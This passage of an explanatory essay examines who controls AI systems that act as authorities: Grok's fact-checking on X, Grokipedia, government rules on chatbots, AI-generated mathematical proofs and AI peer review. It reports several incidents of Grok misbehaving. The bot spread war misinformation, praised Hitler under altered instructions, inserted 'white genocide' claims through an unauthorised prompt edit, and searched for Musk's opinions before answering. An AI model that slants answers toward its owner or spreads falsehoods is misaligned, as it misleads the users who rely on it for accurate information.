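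The British experiment weakens the case for chatbots based on access more than the case based on accuracy. Its participants had no doctor to ask, and the chatbots still helped them no more than a search engine or a public health website, which are also free and quick. Until someone shows that newer chatbots do better with ordinary users, high scores on written cases are a poor reason to send patients to a chatbot instead of a clinic. The evidence is better for giving AI to doctors, who can supply the relevant facts and reject some of the errors. This works only if doctors keep enough skill to disagree with the AI and hospitals give them enough time to do so.

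A doctor who repeatedly gives dangerous advice can lose her licence, but it is less clear who answers for a chatbot's mistakes. Those mistakes can reach millions of people, far more than one doctor treats. The company behind the chatbot may also hold users' medical records. In KFF's poll, 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes.

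Patients who consult a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor's appointment have the most to gain from it, but also the least protection from its errors. They have to decide by themselves whether it was right, whereas a patient who asks about a diagnosis before an appointment will probably hear the doctor's view within days.

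## Grok and Grokipedia: an owner's control over an AI reference source

Elon Musk owns the social network X, the chatbot Grok, which X users ask to settle arguments, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. He bought the network, then called Twitter, in 2022 and founded xAI, the company behind Grok and Grokipedia, in 2023. The two products show how far an owner can decide what an AI system presents as true.

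### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in a reply. It usually answers within seconds, and anyone reading the thread can see the answer. The feature arrived as technology companies were cutting back on human fact-checkers, and *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that users were increasingly turning to chatbots instead. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

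Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered all the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok or to rival company Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests (1,555,275 in a later version), or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases such as "is this true". Their sample of 47,899 replies implies about 8,000 such requests a day.

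Many of these people weren't deferring to Grok. Wack and Warren had an AI model sort the requests, and it classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the bot only to mock whoever wrote the post. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. They found that 77% of users called on it only once and that its replies usually reached few people.

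Grok also confirms true posts more often than human checkers do. Wack and Warren found that it rated 51.4% of posts true when it gave a clear verdict. They cite earlier research in which two American fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Snopes, gave "true" or "mostly true" verdicts 11% and 29% of the time. Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections and rate each other's, never displays a note that confirms a post. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about carried a displayed note.

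It is unclear whether Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project activity for the next three months, then compared the projection with what happened. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell significantly below the projection. But three months is a short basis for a trend, and other changes at X could also explain the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's involvement with a post did not predict whether volunteers later corrected it, and they regard the two systems as complementary. AI is also used within Community Notes, where automated writers produced about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful by January 2026.

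### How Grok compares with fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another, so Grok can do as well as they do while often disagreeing with them. In the first version of a study by Renault and colleagues, which used 100 posts, Grok's rating matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. In the later version, which Wack and Warren cite, the sample was 188 posts rated by three professionals. The figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. In the first version, the versions of Grok that programmers can access directly did better than the bot on X, so the verdict users see depends on how the company sets up the bot as well as on the model behind it.

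These averages may not hold for breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts, and Chopra reports that the researchers found inaccurate and contradictory answers. The bot again spread false claims in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. The British charity Full Fact found multiple errors when it put questions to Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT just before publishing its own articles on the same claims. Users most need a verdict at that stage, when a chatbot can't yet look up the charity's.

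Most of Grok's answers don't name a source that users can check. Wack and Warren found that 30% named a source or gave a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. *Grok Your Facts?*, from the Indian newsletter Deepfake Watch, reported that many replies cited human fact-checking outlets such as BOOM. If people ask Grok instead of visiting these sites, the sites may lose readers and the income that pays for the work Grok relies on.

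Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate when it came from a Republican-leaning account, so Republicans can't have been choosing Grok because it sided with them. In earlier research, professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate.

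In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professionals' fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The most likely reason is that Grok has a famous and politically active owner, although the experiment did not test this.

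### How instructions changed Grok's answers

A controller can choose a chatbot's training data, feedback and system prompt, and can also decide which websites the chatbot consults before answering and which it treats as reliable. The choice of sources matters a great deal in fact-checking. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research led by Matthew DeVerna in which leading models did badly even when they could search the web, but did better when the researchers supplied high-quality evidence.

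In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk had repeated the same claim. The next day, xAI said on X that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

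In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update had exposed the bot to old instructions for 16 hours, including not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company said the underlying model had not changed. Days later, users noticed that a new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, then looked for what the company or Musk might have said. The company rewrote the prompt to discourage this.

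These incidents show that a sentence or two can change what a chatbot tells everyone, and that an employee could make such a change without the company's approval. The method is also imprecise, since nobody at xAI seems to have wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler. Those results were so strange that users noticed within hours, but a small, consistent slant would be much harder to notice. *The New York Times* tested for one in September 2025 by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. Under the July instructions, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, though about a third had moved to the left.

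Musk also wanted to change the model itself. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer false and complained that Grok was repeating the established media. A few days later he announced that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. Users can read a published system prompt, but they would struggle to find out what a company had deleted from billions of pages of training text.

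### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, after attacking Wikipedia as an extension of "legacy media propaganda". Grok wrote about 885,000 articles for the launch, though much of the text came from Wikipedia's volunteers. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared almost all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that 56% of its articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These articles were very similar to the originals. Some articles without the notice also contained copied passages, including one about an Indian power station that reproduced a grammatical mistake from Wikipedia. Articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's than other articles did.

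Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, including more academic ones, but a larger share of its sources are poor. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 42 citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which Wikipedia never cites. They judged sources partly by a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain, which favors Wikipedia, but independent ratings of websites gave similar results. Triedman does part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected with the foundation that runs Wikipedia.

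A later audit, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), looked for political bias in 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. Four AI models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). All four found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties, with ratings rising by 0.22 points for each standard deviation to the right. Politicians from parties that support LGBT equality fared slightly worse in Grokipedia and slightly better in Wikipedia. Party ideology and differences between the AI judges together explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's. These figures don't isolate the effect of ideology, because the judges differed a good deal. With ideology held constant,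 Claude's ratings were 0.47 points higher than Mistral's for Grokipedia and 0.35 points higher for Wikipedia.

The researchers did not compare these ratings with human ones. Most AI models lean left of centre, so they may be more likely to flag a slant to the right than one to the left. Vlahos and colleagues reply that even Grok rated its own encyclopedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. But the difference was small, with Grok rating 70% of Wikipedia's articles and 66% of Grokipedia's as neutral. Some studies also find that Grok itself leans left.

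Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the edits, reversals and arguments remain public. Readers of Grokipedia can only suggest changes, and Grok, which Musk's company controls, decides whether to accept them. Grok also makes suggestions itself, and by early 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On 31 January, a day after the release of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, and it was also responsible for deciding whether to publish that statement.

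The arrangement can work well for readers. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that Grok had accepted 76.5% of factual suggestions and, in the first months, typically decided within about three minutes. It stopped reviewing suggestions on 24 April 2026, and 13,002 in the researchers' sample were still waiting in early August. Users couldn't even get Grokipedia to mention that SpaceX, another Musk company, had gone public in June. Editing had resumed by the end of September, and version 0.3 followed, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). Wikipedia could stop in this way only if all its volunteers stopped editing at once or its host locked the site.

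Grokipedia has grown to more than 6 million articles but has few readers by Wikipedia's standards. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026, and Beutler Ink's *Election day on the horizon for WMF union*, a consultancy's newsletter, puts the monthly figure at 6 to 8 million. Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures imply that people viewed about 7 billion pages of English Wikipedia in October 2025. Even at ten pages per visit to Grokipedia, Wikipedia would have about a hundred times as many page views. Grokipedia's own counter shows 83 million views for its article on Barack Obama, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates of visits and may include automated traffic.

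AI systems use Grokipedia relatively more than people do. In a March 2026 analysis, Ahrefs, a company that studies web searches, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
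| Citations to sources they consider generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Ratings of articles about politicians that found bias | 30% | 39% | Vlahos and colleagues |
| Citations in AI systems' answers | about 25 million | about 356,000 | DiResta and Robertson |

The citation figures are for the first edition, and the company has since rewritten much of the encyclopedia. The articles that Vlahos and colleagues examined shrank from an average of about 15,500 words to 6,500.

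### What Musk's money bought

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion, which let him put Grok in front of all its users. He didn't need approval from an editor or professional body to offer it as a fact-checker. His company can change Grok's instructions at any time and decide who gets an answer. Wack and Warren note that Grok now replies only to paying subscribers when demand is high. Money also bought the computing power to produce millions of Grokipedia articles in months, while Wikipedia's volunteers took many years to write that many.

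Musk's control did not bring Grokipedia many readers or contributors. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions that DiResta and Robertson found on the site, and during the freeze even they could not get anything changed. Grok's answers do not reliably favor Musk's side either. It often rates Republicans' posts as false, and it rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, which Musk wanted to replace. Musk can control what Grok is told to say, but he has much less control over whether Democrats believe it.

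Google may be a more serious rival to Wikipedia, because people already use its search engine and it doesn't have to persuade them to visit a new site. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper which found that AI summaries in Google's search results cut visits to Wikipedia from search engines by about 5%. Google disputes the measure.

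### Governments as controllers

Governments can influence chatbots as customers or as regulators. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers should not build into their models' answers. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke these terms, the developer must pay to shut the system down. Developers can show they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts.

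The order does not cover what companies sell to the public. It could still affect the chatbots the public uses, because a developer that wants government contracts may find it easier to adjust one model than to maintain two. A demand for neutrality also gives the government some power to decide what neutral means. The order itself favors one side of a political dispute by singling out one set of ideas as dogma.

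Chinese rules go much further because they cover services for the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models with two sets of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it isn't supposed to answer and no more than 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer. The second requirement discourages companies from making their models refuse to discuss politics at all.

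In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl and colleagues had models describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable each description was. Western and Chinese models favoured different figures, and a single model's preferences could also change with the language of the question. The title suggests that the makers' views caused these differences, but the study can't separate the effect of those views from that of the training text. A model trained mostly on Chinese text will probably express different opinions even if nobody at the company intends it.

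In their review of earlier work, Vlahos and colleagues report that most leading models lean left of centre, including some from companies that say they aim for even-handedness. Some tests found that Grok also leans left, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. The tests would probably agree more if Musk's stated aims had fully determined Grok's answers.

### Rival models, published instructions and audits

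Anyone who distrusts Grok can ask another chatbot. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. In 13.6% of cases, or about one in seven, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false, which would give a person who asked both a reason to look further. If xAI made Grok much more partisan, such contradictions would become more common and researchers could measure the change. Competitors can sometimes undo what an owner has done to a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify its R1 model, and in 2025 Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

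This protection works only for people who ask more than one chatbot. If Republicans ask Grok and Democrats ask Perplexity, each party could end up with its own authority. The rival models also aren't fully independent. They are trained on much of the same text, and when ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, material from Musk's company reaches people who may have chosen ChatGPT to avoid it.

Published system prompts let outsiders spot a suspicious instruction and test what it does. But publication did not prevent Grok's Hitler posts, which came less than two months after xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025. A published prompt reveals little about the training data, the feedback or the ranking of search results, and users have to trust that it is complete and is the one in use.

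Outside auditors found Grokipedia's copied text, poor sources and five-month freeze without the company's help. Indicator now runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most fact-checking requests to Grok. This monitoring depends on access that the owner can take away. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia's public feed of edits stopped working in early 2026. After a mass rewrite in March, its records listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, even when the changes were still in the articles. By the time the researchers published their findings, readers had been getting outdated articles for more than three months.

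Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose stricter conditions for trusting such systems. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, they argue that AI systems should demonstrate their competence, make falsifiable claims, and come with technical records of where information originated. By that standard, Grok's many references to unnamed reports are a serious fault, because readers can't check them. The proposal isn't binding, though, and the researchers' own employer controls some of the most widely used AI systems. A law could require companies to keep accurate edit records and give researchers access to them, which would limit owners' control without letting officials decide what chatbots should say.

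## Mathematics and peer review: who certifies a result and its importance

A company that announces a theorem can publish a proof that anyone with a large enough computer can check, whereas readers of Grok's verdicts usually have to take them on trust. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Much of the argument that followed was about what the results were worth and who deserved credit.

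Someone has to establish that a theorem is true, decide whether it matters, and assign credit for it. The same specialists used to do all three, so these powers were hard to tell apart. A journal's referees, the experts who read a paper before publication, checked the proof and told the editor whether it was interesting enough to print. Hiring and prize committees then looked at whose name was on the paper.

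### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians have long had to trust much of one another's work because no one can personally verify every result they build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Proof assistants are programs that take over part of the checking. In Lean, the most popular one, someone writes a theorem and its proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that users have to trust the kernel but not the source of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a chatbot wrote it.

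The kernel can't tell whether the code states the theorem that people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A careless programmer might write that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean would accept it as well-formed and then reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the programmer accidentally required both n ≥ 3 and n < 3, for example, the statement would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

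An expert can spot such mistakes in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. A recent attempt merely to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines that were not in Lean's carefully checked main library. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof ran to thousands of pages. To understand what Axiom proved, a reader needs definitions contained in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post says its writer had met no one who claimed to have checked all of those lines carefully, and it considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

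Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of code. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, then succeeded on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone may check such a proof, but few people own the hardware, and a checker who borrows it from the company is a little less independent.

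### The results of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems, including whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations. OpenAI published a solution to that problem on 8 September 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid reach infinite speed. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The model's training had begun only on 28 August, and the pace surprised the company's mathematicians.

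On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 groups as full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

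About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of those without it because of a sign error. It also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The code did not always cover a paper's main claim, and OpenAI never said that it did. According to Xena, about 38 of 290 theorems came with Lean code that did not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

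The third release followed on 26 October, when OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. By comparison, specialists took about three years to confirm Grigori Perelman's 2003 proof of the Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) describes another result from the same day, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a central assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems.

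Other results soon followed. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November. He announced it in a four-page note and published 17 million lines of Lean the same day. In early December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also shares its finer, "smooth" structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which needs a separate check.

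The power to establish truth has therefore shifted a long way, but mostly to Lean rather than to OpenAI or its model. A mathematician who believes a theorem because Lean accepted the proof is trusting Lean's kernel and whoever checked the statement, not the AI that wrote the proof. She would have the same reason to believe it if a stranger had sent it in. For the papers without code, readers still have to trust the model, wait for a referee or work through the argument themselves.

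A company keeps more control over what happens before a proof appears. It chooses which problems its model works on, when to announce the answers, and whether to disclose the failures. Outsiders could not use the model behind the October results, so they couldn't try it on their own problems.

### Understanding as the goal

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, protested in a declaration. Tao (2026), who also signed it, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but objected to companies' use of such problems as a benchmark.

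The medallists argue that mathematicians want to understand the structure of shapes and numbers, but understanding is hard to measure. Great problems became famous because nobody could solve them without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that understanding had grown. Over years of work, other mathematicians then analysed the ideas in talks and seminars and simplified them until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for this kind of insight. If a machine can produce the solution without anyone learning the ideas, the solution is no longer a good sign of progress.

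They also fear harm to mathematicians. Supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and a student gains little if a model has already solved the problem. Companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or citations to the earlier work they used. The medallists say that AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive" unless willing mathematicians develop them, and that large numbers of true-or-false answers could crowd out new thinking.

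This last fear is a forecast, and a few weeks of releases could hardly have confirmed it. The medallists also have something to lose, since many of them became famous by solving hard problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, acknowledges that theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades and has shaped hiring and promotion. Mathematicians were therefore rewarding this proxy before AI companies used it as a benchmark. Rewarding it did less harm when only people could prove theorems.

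More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the standard for understanding has always changed. He points out that no single person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and says that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof. His example is a good one, but it supports the medallists in one respect, because each part of the original classification had human authors who could explain it, whereas nobody may understand any part of a new AI proof.

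By late October OpenAI had accepted much of this. In its announcement of the local smoothing proof, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to convert into understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the new results and advise on how to release them. Both sides now agreed that a proof was not enough, but they still disagreed about who should organise the work of understanding it.

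The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) was the main critic on this point. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group of nine instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026) says members receive no money from AI companies and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public. Hairer had signed the medallists' declaration, while another member, Timothy Gowers, published his reasons for not signing it. AGMAI states it has no decision-making power at any company.

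AGMAI asked mathematicians how to release AI-generated results responsibly and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they do so anyway, AGMAI wants them to publish the results as soon as possible and pay for the work of understanding them. Existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money, it says, because the development of understanding "should not be directed by AI labs".

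OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for the 722 manuscripts, but it followed only some of it:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Put results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | OpenAI did so for ten |
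| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | OpenAI gave the number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | About 45% of manuscripts had some Lean code |
| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes itself |

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advisers' description of this release as "the beginning, not the completion". Later that month, the advisers asked OpenAI to release a result immediately, in a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians. OpenAI had said it was waiting until the Lean code was complete, and it now was. The advisers said they respected the scientists whom OpenAI had asked to lead the work, but that everyone should have the same access.

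Mathematicians still mostly decide what matters. The results impressed people largely because earlier generations had called the problems important. But there are early signs of change. Leech and colleagues report that the October release covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, a ranking that AI systems had drawn up. Nobody can study 722 manuscripts at once, so a company that pays for the workshops and picks the shepherds has some say over which results receive attention, and attention is a large part of what makes a theorem important. This is why AGMAI demands that someone else distribute the money.

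Mass formalisation raises a similar problem. After the October release, some enthusiasts called for AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. Seven mathematicians who work on formalisation and welcome AI's help warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Whoever writes the definitions in a shared library decides how everyone who uses it later must phrase a theorem. The Harvard summit likewise recommended that subject experts guide the building of these libraries.

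### Who gets the credit

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with Alpöge. According to Live Science, he says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Outsiders can't check this without access to the company's records. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which shows that a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force.

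Authorship had already become an issue in May, when OpenAI published a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof at the end. The post agrees in this case but expects trouble later. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper.

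The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) followed on 2 June, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It affirms what it calls the humanity of authorship, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. Others refused because they thought that an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration but concedes that its position is political and doesn't follow logically from the idea of an author. Anthropic has gone the other way and lists Claude as an author, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

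These conventions differ partly because an author's name used to identify who had the ideas, who would answer questions about them and who was to blame for a mistake. Naming Claude shows where the argument came from, while naming OpenAI shows who can correct the record, as the company did when it withdrew its three faulty papers within a day. Naming a person makes sense if that person understands the proof, which AGMAI describes as the traditional norm. A model may be able to answer detailed questions about its own proof better than anyone else, but it has no career to lose if the answers are wrong.

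Many mathematicians use AI in smaller ways. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from it, according to Quanta. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements, and opens with his own, which discloses that he used a chatbot to check facts and look up words. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, examined what authors disclosed in a week of new papers from two fields, and set out to write to some of them about their duty to report their methods. Voluntary statements probably undercount AI use, since authors who don't disclose it may get more of the credit.

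Some departments may soon stop treating the first proof as the main achievement. The Harvard CMSA report recommends this, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work. It says committees should credit people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, ask good questions or maintain shared libraries. They should also value a mathematician's independent proof even if an AI has proved the same result. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) predicts that an "ownership culture" based on priority will give way to one that values judgment and communication. It recommends that hiring committees give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examination instead of relying on papers alone.

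It is too early to know whether committees will adopt these proposals. If they do, mathematicians will keep the power to assign credit but use it to reward different work. That would protect their standing but make hiring more subjective. A proof by an unknown student in a poor country used to be hard to ignore. Committees that discount proofs and rely on conversation may find it easier to favour people they already know.

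### AI reviewers at conferences

Papers now take little effort to produce, but refereeing one still takes an expert many hours. The problem is worst in computer science, where the main conferences must judge tens of thousands of submissions within a few months. Most of these papers report experiments, and proof assistants cannot be used to check whether an experiment was well designed or its result worth knowing. Some conferences have therefore given part of the reviewing to AI, and many reviewers have used AI without permission.

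The largest open trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how every main-track paper received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human ones. The multi-stage system could use software tools and reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. Its reviews carried no scores, and people made the decisions.

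The organisers then surveyed authors and members of the programme committee. Respondents found the AI reviews useful and, on average, rated them above the human reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. These ratings are stronger evidence than a layperson's opinion of medical advice, because authors know their own papers well and can often tell when a reviewer has misread one. But authors may also be more generous to a review that can't get their paper rejected, whereas a human reviewer who finds a serious flaw usually gives a low score too. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on a benchmark of scientific weaknesses, where it found many more than a language model given a simple prompt.

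AI can also assess the work of human reviewers. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference. An AI system read human reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, for example where a comment was too vague to act on. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. This comes close to making AI the standard for judging experts, although reviewers could ignore the suggestions without penalty.

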